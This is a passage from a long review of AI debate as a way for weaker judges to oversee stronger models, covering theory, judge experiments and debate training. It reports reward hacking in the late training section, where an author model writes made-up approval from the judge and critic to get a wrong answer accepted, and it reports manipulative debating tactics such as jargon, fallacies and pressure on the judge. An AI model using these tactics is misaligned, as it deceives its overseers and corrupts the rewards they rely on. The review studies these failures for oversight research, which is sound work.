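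It also requires stability, so that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't greatly change the conclusion. The argument that x is prime is unstable because x is prime if all 1,000 claims are certain, but may well be composite if each is only 99.9% likely. Requiring stability rules out this kind of trick, but an honest proof with 1,000 necessary steps has the same structure, so the promise probably doesn't cover it unless the prover can find a more robust argument for the same conclusion.

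### A test with real models

Guan and Hou trained language models on this protocol using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover started from the claim that a certain answer was correct and broke it into smaller claims. Two commercial models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, supplied the ground truth for the simplest claims by majority vote over several checks.

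The prover and the estimator began as copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. After every batch of debates, the researchers trained the estimator to reduce its Brier score. If the estimator gives a claim probability p, its score is (1 − p)² when the claim is true and p² when it is false, so always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. Every fifth iteration, the researchers trained the prover by reinforcement learning to find claims on which the estimator was wrong and to reach correct final answers.

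Neither model learned much in up to 100 iterations. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score fluctuated without clearly improving. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly differed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the largest took four days to train for 120 iterations.

A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version suggests why. The prover's first smaller claim didn't represent the original claim, and its next had no direct connection with the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout, even though it was given the passage. Checking an irrelevant claim gives little evidence about the original question, so the reward becomes noisy and both models can learn little from it.

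| What the theory assumes | What Guan and Hou observed |
|---|---|
| The estimator is well calibrated | No consistent improvement despite direct training |
| The prover splits claims in a stable way | Smaller claims drifted away from the original |
| Each side responds as well as possible to the other | The prover hardly changed, and its reward stayed near zero or below |
| The final checks are reliable | Rewards were noisy and only weakly related to correctness |

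Guan and Hou conclude that the problem is structural and not just a matter of scale, because reinforcement learning may not find a strategy that is optimal in theory. Their results support the claim about reinforcement learning better than the claim that the problem is structural. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters struggle with passages of this length, and Guan and Hou list model size and the shallow debates as limitations. They also describe the agents as exploiting weaknesses in the estimator, but a prover that barely changes can't have learned to exploit much. The study never reached the point at which obfuscation would matter, so it doesn't show whether the protocol prevents it.

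Irving said in the interview with 80,000 Hours that obfuscated arguments still have no good solution. He expects them to affect any method in which models help to supervise models more capable than people, whether or not the models debate. He hopes that his new organisation, Resolution, can make progress through theory and small experiments. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a public debate from August 2026 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, said that aligning superintelligent AI was more or less beyond current human institutions. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

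### Learning what the judge accepts

In the arguments for debate, the debaters already know the judge's rule, but during training they have to discover it from the judge's verdicts. Lechner and colleagues think this deserves more attention than computing power. They doubt that any AI system will solve the hardest NP problems, let alone the hardest PSPACE problems. If AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, appears to solve such a problem, it has probably learned regularities in natural proteins. An AI system's main advantage over its judge may likewise be what it has learned.

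In this model, training is a series of T rounds, each with a question whose true answer is 0 or 1. A Proposer states an answer and argues for it, a Responder argues against it, and the judge announces which answer the debate supports. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, and they never see the true answer. A round counts as a mistake if the Proposer states the wrong answer. For every judge in the set, some line of argument for the true answer succeeds against every reply, which is the condition from the 2018 theorem.

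Rewarding each side for winning can fail here, because a Responder facing a Proposer that always has an unanswerable argument loses every round whatever it does. A lazy Responder therefore has the same worst case as a diligent one. Lechner and colleagues give an example with one question and two possible arguments. The judge announces the truth regardless of the reply if the Proposer uses the first argument, but announces whatever the Responder says if the Proposer uses the second. A quarter of the time, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the second argument. If the Responder lazily repeats that answer, the Proposer wins, has no incentive to change, and is wrong in every later round as well. The expected number of mistakes over T rounds is therefore at least T/4, which grows without limit.

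Lechner and colleagues fix this example by changing the Responder's objective to regret, which counts only the rounds it lost but could have won. The Responder now contradicts the Proposer whenever this might help, and the Proposer finds the right answer after 1.5 defeats on average. They also prove that the total number of mistakes can't exceed the two debaters' combined regret.

Even minimising regret doesn't always prevent failure. In another example, one special question has an unknown answer, which the judge announces whatever the debaters say. The answer to every other question is 0, but the Proposer can defend it reliably only by guessing a secret bit that differs for each question. Debaters that cooperate to make as few mistakes as possible make at most one, because they answer 0 to the ordinary questions and learn the special answer the first time the judge announces it. Adversaries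 that minimise their worst-case regret can make T/2 mistakes in T rounds. The secret bits can make any Proposer lose half of its rounds, so guessing at random on the special question every time doesn't increase its worst-case regret. A Proposer that does this is wrong half the time if the special question comes up in every round.

A Proposer that remembered the special answer would make at most one mistake, yet it would have the same worst-case regret as one that didn't. The adversarial objective fails because it ranks the two equally, not because competition makes the answer impossible to learn. The proof therefore supports a narrower claim than Lechner and colleagues make when they describe this as a case in which adversaries can't learn and cooperating debaters can.

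### What a few wrong verdicts can cost

The remaining results concern judges that sometimes give the wrong verdict. They use a number d, the debate learning dimension, which measures how hard it is to learn from a given set of possible judges. It is the lowest limit on mistakes that cooperating debaters can guarantee using a strategy without random choices, when every verdict follows the true judge's rule. If d is 10, the best such strategy makes at most 10 mistakes, whatever the questions are.

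Lechner and colleagues show that for every d there is a set of judges for which k wrong verdicts can force a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. Their construction has one question and 4d possible arguments. Either the answer is 0 and the judge always says "0", or the answer is 1 and the judge says "1" only in response to a single secret argument. The two debaters can try two arguments per round, so with a reliable judge they test all 4d in 2d rounds. By alternating between the answers 0 and 1 during those rounds, they make only d mistakes. But if the judge can wrongly say "0" up to k times, the debaters have to try each argument k + 1 times to rule it out, and they keep making mistakes while they do.

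The proof allows a numerical example. With d = 10 and k = 1,000, any strategy makes about 10,000 mistakes in expectation over 40,000 rounds. Wrong verdicts in at most 2.5% of the rounds thus lead to wrong answers in about 25%. In ordinary online learning, a learner sees the label of each item after predicting it, and k of the labels may be wrong. The best known bound on its mistakes is

$$k+O\left(\sqrt{kL}+L\right)$$

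where L plays the role of d and the O term means at most some constant multiple of the expression in brackets. For large k, the first term dominates, so the learner's error rate approaches the rate of wrong labels. In debate it may never do so.

For any set of judges with a finite d, a randomised strategy can still keep the expected number of mistakes to at most 16kd. It runs 4k copies of the best learner and gives the majority's answer. One copy, chosen at random, supplies the arguments, and only that copy learns from the verdict, so each wrong verdict can mislead only one copy.

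Debate is so sensitive to wrong verdicts because a verdict is only indirect evidence of the truth. In another example, three-quarters of all pairs of arguments lead the judge to the true answer. Debaters that argue at random and follow the majority of past verdicts make fewer than 9 mistakes on average. If the judge gives the wrong answer in a random third of the rounds, the truth appears in only ⅔ × ¾ = ½ of the verdicts. The verdicts then contain no information about the true answer, so no strategy can do better than guessing.

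These results don't predict how often language models will make mistakes after debate training. Lechner and colleagues choose the judges, questions and wrong verdicts to make learning as hard as possible. The arguments in their constructions are arbitrary symbols, so finding one that works gives little indication of which others will. Language models are trained on a great deal of human argument and can already predict fairly well what persuades a judge. In practice, a judge's occasional errors may also be scattered instead of falling where they do the most harm, although a model that learns to exploit its judge will tend to produce cases in which the judge errs.

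The comparison with ordinary online learning also assumes labels, which debate is supposed to do without. Where labels exist, the result is a reason to train on them directly. The case for cooperation has a similar gap. Cooperating debaters are supposed to minimise their mistakes, but a developer can't count mistakes on a question with no known answer, and so can't reward the models for avoiding them. The developer can still reward winning, since that requires only the judge's verdict.

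## What a judge gains from reading a debate

A developer can give a judge a debate to read without training any of the models involved. This tests an assumption behind debate training, that a judge gives better verdicts after reading both sides, but it cannot show whether debate makes models more honest. The results vary widely, largely because of differences in what the judge could already see and how much the critic knew.

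### Debates about a hidden text

The first clear success had people in every role. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to argue about science fiction stories. The judge saw a question and two possible answers but not the story. The debaters had read the story and could show the judge short quotations from it, which the software marked as genuine. The judge decided when to stop and received the score

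$$S=\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who stopped at once, undecided between the two answers, scored −1. One who was 80% sure of the right answer after three extra rounds scored −0.47, so the rounds were worth their cost.

Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In a consultancy, one person defended a single answer, which was wrong half the time. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge erred, the cause was that the consultant kept the relevant evidence from the judge, which is harder to do when an opponent can quote the missing passage. In the debates, 46% of the errors arose because the honest debater overlooked an argument or piece of evidence. When GPT-4 argued in place of people, judges were no more accurate with debate than with consultancy.

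Later models argued better. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues again let only the debaters see the text. After reading debates between models, AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% for those without help, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%.

Debate can easily help a judge who cannot see the text under discussion, because almost any honest quotation supplies facts the judge lacks. A judge of a proof or a computer program, by contrast, has the whole work available and may still fail to see what is wrong. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, compared the two situations on nine tasks with 128 questions each. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Judges did clearly better with debate than alone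 only when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, and even then debate did no better than giving the judge the text. On the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science, debate had a small advantage or none.

Consultancy was also a weak baseline, because the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, and a strong model that can choose its answer is usually right more often than that. Later studies therefore tend to use open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it would give anyway.

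### A critic for work the judge can see

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested newer models on work that the judge could see in full. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. Another copy of the same model, the critic, reads the solution and says whether it agrees and why. After two further rounds of speeches, a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is right. They compared this with open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

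The experiments, published in May 2026, used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The programming problems come with test cases that show whether a program works. In the puzzles, the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the next grid exactly. A month later, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added more than 700 competition mathematics problems.

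They measured the judge by macro-F1, the average of two scores:

$$F_1^{\text{right}}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}\qquad F_1^{\text{wrong}}=\frac{2\,TN}{2\,TN+FP+FN}$$

The letters mean the same as in the earlier example of 100 solutions, 30 of them wrong. The lenient judge has an F1 of 0.86 on correct solutions and 0.48 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.67. The strict judge, with the same accuracy, has a macro-F1 of 0.76. A judge that accepts everything gets 0.41, because its F1 on wrong solutions is zero.

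| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
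| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five of the eight rows as successes for debate over consultancy. The exceptions are gpt-oss on programming and the smallest Qwen judge on both of its tasks. In the three successes on puzzles and programming, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while it rejected about as many right ones as before. Accepting fewer wrong solutions is the more useful improvement for a judge that supplies rewards, since accepting a wrong solution teaches the model to repeat it.

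In mathematics, however, the comparison with consultancy overstates the benefit of debate. With gpt-oss, debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points, but the judge did just as well when it read only the solution. The proposer's defence had made the judge too ready to agree, and the critic only offset this. For the larger Qwen pair, debate's advantage was 15.5 points over consultancy but only 4.9 over the solution alone. Compared with the solution alone, debate helped noticeably in four rows, by 15 to 19 points in three of them.

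A commenter on the June post objected that macro-F1 favours judges with balanced verdicts, so that even random guessing scores better when it is evenly split. Elasky and colleagues replied with accuracy figures. Debate raised accuracy over consultancy by 2.5 to 10.9 points in the five successful rows, and by at most 1.5 points in the other three, which was not significant. The benefit is therefore real but often smaller than it appears in macro-F1. It also depends on the prompt. A simpler prompt raised the larger Qwen judge's consultancy score on programming and cut debate's lead from 14.0 points to 7.3.

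Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the successful pairs in the original experiments. The judge gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases whether it read the full debate or only the solution and the critic's opening statement. One independent critique was enough, and it takes less compute than a debate. Rebuttals may still be useful when models train on debates, which these experiments did not involve.

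### What makes a critic useful

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped when it offered what they call a usable advantage. This requires the critic to be better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge to check the critic's claims instead of trusting them.

A critic's ability should be compared with its judge's. All the debaters in the May experiments were better at checking solutions than at producing them, including those whose critiques did not help. On programming, the gpt-oss critic classified solutions slightly worse than its judge did alone, and the critic in the weaker Qwen pair was only 0.7 points better than its judge, so these critics had almost nothing to add. In the three pairs where debate worked, the judge's score after reading the critique came within 3 points of the critic's own.

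To find out whether judges checked the claims, the researchers counted how many judgements with the right verdict contained the judge's own working. With a critic present, the figure was 91–100% for the successful pairs. For the gpt-oss judge, it was 67–82% without a critic but only 16–31% with one. For the smallest Qwen judge, it fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. Both judges tended to summarise the critic's statement as if it were a witness's testimony.

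The evidence that checking matters is weaker than the evidence about the critic's ability. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The larger Qwen judge had seemed to check nearly everything, yet in the June figures its recall, roughly the share of cases it classified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. For the gpt-oss judge, which rarely checked, recall fell by less, from 0.903 to 0.564. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the fall. But a judge can also write out its own working at length and still reach the critic's verdict. Elasky and colleagues now think that much of the benefit probably comes from judges approving the verdict of a better classifier.

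If so, a developer might as well use the critic's verdict directly. A separate judge is useful when the critic has a reason to mislead. These critics had no such reason, because nobody had trained them to win and they were free to agree with the proposer. The commenter similarly wrote that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accept that their format is not adversarial.

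### An audit before using a critic

Elasky and colleagues recommend that developers test for a usable advantage before using debate to supply rewards. Their two questions, whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge will verify what the critic says, translate into a short procedure:

1. Collect solutions with known answers from the tasks, and preferably the model, that the judge will be grading.
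2. Ask the judge and the critic to classify these solutions separately, and compare their macro-F1 scores. If the critic is not clearly ahead, a critique is unlikely to help.
3. Give the judge the critic's opening statement and read a sample of the resulting judgements. Count how often the judge tests a claim for itself, for example by running the critic's counterexample through the program.

The June figures are a reason to also separate the cases where the critic was right from those where it was wrong. Suppose the lenient judge from the earlier example works with a critic whose verdicts match the strict judge's. The critic's macro-F1 is 0.76 and the judge's is 0.67, so the pair passes the second step. The critic still makes 22 mistakes in 100 solutions, objecting to 16 that are right and approving 6 that are wrong. A judge that copies the critic will repeat all 22, however much working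 it writes down. The developer can check how often the judge disagreed with the critic in those 22 cases.

The rule is based on a small number of model pairs, and in every pair the critic and the judge came from the same model family. A critic from another developer might notice different errors. The audit also requires known answers, and a result on programming problems may not hold for essays.

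### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge of factual claims often has a view before the debate starts. If most judges start with the right answer, a debate has few errors to correct and can easily make their judgements worse. Judges who start with the wrong answer have much more room to improve. Carro and colleagues at the University of Buenos Aires designed their study around this problem.

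The researchers chose ten topics in science and technology that few people know well and wrote a true and a false general belief about each. For example, somebody who thinks that supersonic airliners never existed will probably think that American policy in the 1970s concerned research rather than an existing market. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges in each experiment to hold the true general belief and half the false one. Each judge chose between two specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and then chose again. The first choice shows what the judge believed without help, and comparing it with the second shows changes both from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

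The five experiments with people had 507 participants, each of whom judged a single debate or consultancy. In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). In the consultancy experiment, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8% (p = 1.0). These percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, so 15 more judges were right after the debate than before it. But the debate group started below 50%, so even a debate that only left them unsure would have raised their accuracy toward 50%. With 92 people, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues therefore have good evidence that debate corrects false beliefs, but weaker evidence that people end up right more often than not.

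Each AI judge read about 200 debates and saw every pair of claims in both orders. Some judges received no instructions about what to believe. Others had a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) that assigned them either the true or the false general belief.

| AI judge | Accuracy with no assigned belief | p | Accuracy with an assigned belief | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | .044 | 51.5% → 52.5% | 1.0 |
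| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | .16 | 52.5% → 53.8% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 1.0 | 50.3% → 60.1% | < .001 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 1.0 | 53.8% → 60.9% | .022 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | .068 | 52.3% → 50.8% | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | < .01 | – | – |

Reading both sides strengthened whichever belief the Claude Sonnet 4 judges had been assigned, an effect that average accuracy can hide. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges assigned the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those assigned the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro judges overcame the false belief more often, with their accuracy rising from 3.5% to 20.2%.

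Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information and less when it has to overturn a belief. The AI judges probably knew many of the facts from their training data, which would explain why they started with high scores and gained little. Claude Sonnet 4 may also have been too close to the debaters in ability to learn much from them, while Gemma-3-4B was probably too weak to follow the arguments. The results with assigned beliefs are harder to interpret, because the prompt told the judge both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the debate gave good reasons. Models may simply differ in which instruction they prioritize.

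Prior beliefs also mattered in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), where people judged claims about COVID-19. Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% after a debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultancy. Judges with sceptical views responded similarly to debate and consultancy.

Combining several judges helped people more than it helped models. In the Buenos Aires study, majority votes among human judges were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards (p = .028). Letting the human judges discuss the debate added nothing. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = .022). In groups of three copies, a judge that alone had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while one that alone had the wrong answer switched to the right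 one only 17.7% of the time. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did improve through discussion, from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = .006).

### Cooperation in place of debate

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, presented July 2026) argues that a weak judge cannot reliably choose between two sophisticated arguments, so the stronger models should settle as much as possible between themselves. In the paper's method, two models answer a question independently. If their answers differ, each reads the other's argument and looks for the crux, the premise or step that causes the disagreement. Each model can then keep its answer or adopt the other's. The exchange ends when they agree or after five turns. The judge then reads the exchange and answers the question. In the debate version, neither model may change its answer.

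The test used 620 expert-level questions on which one of the two models was initially right and the other wrong. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| What the judge read | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question only | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent sets of arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |

Disagreement Resolution did better than debate in 10 of 12 combinations of judge, models and question set, and in 8 of them the difference was statistically significant.

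One of the two answers was always right, so a judge that picked between them at random would score 50%. The debates therefore gave these judges nothing useful beyond the two answers. A judge that always chose the stronger model's answer would score 64.6%, slightly more than the judges scored with Disagreement Resolution.

The judge contributes very little to the cooperative method. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases on every question set, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. If the models agree on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap, the judge will almost certainly accept it. Choosing only questions on which the models initially disagree also leaves out those where both make the same mistake. Such cases are common, as Yue and Vance found for judges from different developers, and they contain no disagreement for debate or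 cooperation to resolve.

Whether debate beat cooperation depended on the judge's ability. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were the experts, cooperation beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judge on each question set, but was 3.7 and 2.8 points worse for the two stronger judges. Jiang and colleagues think that a stronger judge can learn something from the disagreement itself, and that a weaker one finds an agreed answer easier to verify. But the weak judge accepted nearly every agreed answer, so cooperation more likely helped because the experts were in effect making the decision for it. Letting them decide is reasonable if they are honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume, but a dishonest expert would only have to persuade the other one to get a false answer accepted.

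### Confirmation bias and persuasive style

A judge who knows a strong model's answer tends to look for reasons to believe it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave each of 106 people 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that GPT-4 was usually right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the participants also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research.

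After doing this research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many looked for something that contradicted the answer, failed to find it and took that as confirmation. The guiding questions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, and those who did not were right 74% of the time (p = .19). Neither group did better than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer from GPT-4. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts thought that only 39% of the questions it suggested would lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

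A preliminary experiment with 192 people came closer to debate. Its model, GPT-3.5, was right 75% of the time alone. People who discussed the questions with it were right only 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model. Those who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, not significantly different from the model. Showing both sides may have reduced the harm, but it gave no advantage over trusting the model. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to compare new methods with open consultancy and with deference to the model. They did not test debates of several turns. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026), which Recchia co-wrote, examines debate without a fixed structure.

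Style can also influence a judge, whichever side is right. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment at Brown University with 369 people. Each read one debate between models about which of two suspects had committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique: padding, jargon, logical fallacies or anchoring (using early information to frame everything that follows). The researchers applied each technique to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in others.

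The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (p = .002, 95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was significant. The researchers kept only manipulated debates that moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so arbitrary padding would probably shift verdicts less.

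The opponent in these debates never responded to the manipulation, because the researchers rewrote only one side's speeches. Nobody pointed out a fallacy or asked what the jargon meant. The experiment therefore shows that a second speaker does not automatically protect a judge from such techniques, but it did not test how much an opponent could help by exposing them.

### Separating critique from opposition

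Debate gives the judge an independent view of the work and sets that view against the author's. A few of the experiments separate these two contributions.

One way to measure what debate adds is to keep the same two advocates and change only whether they argue with each other. Jiang and colleagues' judges were right 57.0% of the time after reading two experts' separate arguments and 49.2% after reading a debate between them. Elasky and Nakasako had found a larger loss in February 2026, in experiments that preceded the ones with a critic. Two copies of GPT-5-mini each wrote a program, and GPT-5-nano judged whether each program was correct. It accepted 30% of the wrong programs when it saw no arguments, 39% when each copy defended its own program separately, and 90% after a debate. When both programs were wrong, the judge's accuracy was 62% after separate defences and 11% after a debate. Elasky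 and Nakasako suggest that the judge saw two confident models answering each other's objections and concluded that one of them had to be right.

The May experiments added an independent critique without requiring opposition, and the critic's first statement produced almost all of the gain. On programming problems, judges who read two independent consultants still did worse than judges who read a debate, so the improvement came from having someone check the solution and not just from extra text or computing.

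The best evidence for requiring opposition comes from a variant of debate that Kenton and colleagues tested in 2024, in which one debater argued for the answer it preferred and the other had to argue against it. The judge did much better than in open consultancy when the first debater was wrong, and slightly worse when it was right. Requiring opposition guarantees an objection to every wrong answer, but it also produces objections to right ones. A critic that is free to agree doesn't have to object to right answers, but it may miss errors in wrong ones.

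When the judge can see the work, most of the measured benefit comes from an independent critique by a more capable model. Having an opponent adds most when one side controls evidence that the judge cannot see, as in the debates about hidden stories, because the opponent has a reason to reveal what the other side left out. In theory, opposition should also make a critic search harder for flaws, but only if the critic gains something by winning, and the AI critics in these experiments were just told to argue.

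## Training debaters against a fixed judge

Debate training encourages the critic to argue well by rewarding it whenever the judge rules against the author. But the judge stays fixed while the debaters learn, so it may be easier for either side to exploit the judge than to argue well.

### The training loop

The 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind shows how the loop works:

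1. The author reads a mathematics problem, reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. The critic reads the problem and the solution, reasons in private and writes a critique.
3. The frozen judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the author's final answer is correct.
4. If a share r of the votes favours the author, the author earns r and the critic earns 1 − r.
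5. The training algorithm makes well-rewarded responses more likely, and the updated model plays the next round.

One model plays both roles, with a different prompt for each. For each problem, the algorithm picks one turn at random and samples several versions of it, keeping everything before it the same. Suppose it picks the critique, and three critiques of the same faulty solution leave the author with 6, 3 and 1 of the eight votes. The critic earns 0.25, 0.625 and 0.875, so training moves it towards the third critique. When the algorithm picks the solution, the model writes a new critique of each sampled solution, and training favours the solutions that keep the most votes.

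None of these steps uses the correct answer, so training rewards the author when the judge accepts a wrong solution and the critic when the judge rejects a right one.

### Early evidence from hidden texts

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues at New York University were the first to show that training models to win debates can make a judge more accurate. Their debaters argued about short stories, and the judge could read only the quotations the debaters chose to show it. One debater had to defend the right answer to a question and the other a wrong one, and each gave two speeches.

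The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on human verdicts to serve as the judge, partly because the original model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. The debaters started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which first imitated debates by people and by GPT-4, then debated against itself. At each turn it wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers continued the debate from each one until the judge gave a verdict. They used a modified form of direct preference optimisation to train the model to prefer speeches that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

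The model's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. On 433 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants given the same kind of training also became more persuasive, convincing the judge 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge became no more accurate.

Training also led debaters to quote almost twice as much of the story. Consultants came to quote less, and 98% of the quoted material in their second speeches repeated the first. The debaters' win rates with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with an untrained GPT-4o judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they had probably learned some quirks of the judge they trained against.

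Debaters' replies to each other added little to the judge's accuracy. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates. It was right 75% of the time after reading two consultants who had not seen each other's arguments. Debates with one speech per side also worked as well as those with two. The judge seems to have benefited mainly from seeing the evidence for both answers. Because the researchers assigned the answers, the experiment could not show whether debate training improves a model's own answers, which is what a developer ultimately wants from it.

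### Debate training on mathematics

Kenton and colleagues let the author choose its own answer and measured how often that answer was right. The author and critic came from a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. They used half of the problems for training and half for validation. The judge could solve about 66% of them on its own. The author's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it.

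In the baseline, the same judge rewarded the author without seeing a critique, as in ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers also trained a model with true labels, using a program that compared the model's final answer with the reference answer. This gave an approximate ceiling for the other methods.

Without a critic, the judge's rewards kept rising while its MCC fell steadily. The author's accuracy rose to an early peak and then declined. With a critic, rewards rose less, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the author's accuracy levelled off near its peak.

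| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| True labels | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Kenton and colleagues say that debate recovered about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true labels. The figure comes from the unrounded peaks:

$$\frac{0.7474-0.7263}{0.7730-0.7263}=\frac{0.0211}{0.0467}\approx 0.45$$

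The percentage sounds large because the whole gap is less than five points. It is also uncertain, and would be 23% if debate's true peak lay at the lower end of its interval. The ceiling comes from a single training run, versus three for the baseline and four for debate. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

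Stability after the peak matters more in practice, because a developer without the true answers cannot tell when to stop training. A method that holds its accuracy is therefore safer than one that reaches a good level only briefly.

Slower training could explain part of this stability but is unlikely to explain all of it. The debate runs used a learning rate a quarter of the baseline's, and only about half of each batch trained the author's solutions. To see whether the debaters were still learning, Kenton and colleagues played versions from different points in training against each other. Both roles seemed to have largely stopped improving after about 40% of the steps, and accuracy stayed steady from then on. A baseline with the lower learning rate would settle the question.

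Simpler remedies without a critic failed. When the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, reward hacking began sooner, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. When the author had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower than the baseline's and then fell faster.

### What the author and critic learned to write

In the baseline, the author learned to write comments approving its own work in the voice of the judge or an imaginary critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

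In one problem, a secretary always types the letter on top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, letter 8 is typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the letters that remain. The author assumed that letter 9 would always come next and answered 128. The right answer is 704, because letter 9 may already be typed or may arrive later in the afternoon. The solution ended with a long passage of made-up approval from the judge and critic, and the real judge accepted the solution.

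With a real critic present, the author's late solutions no longer showed this behaviour, although they still relied on shortcuts. The critic sometimes did what it is meant to do in theory. In one problem, the author assumed that a quantity could reach the lowest value its calculation allowed. The critic explained in fewer than 100 words that the equation had only one real root at that value instead of the three required. The judge worked through the point and rejected the solution.

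In other, much weaker critiques, the critic complained about ambiguous wording in the problems and sometimes objected to correct solutions. According to Kenton and colleagues' blog post, it also used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge had to rule against the author. These tactics did not ruin training, but they show that the critic was learning to influence the judge as well as to find errors.

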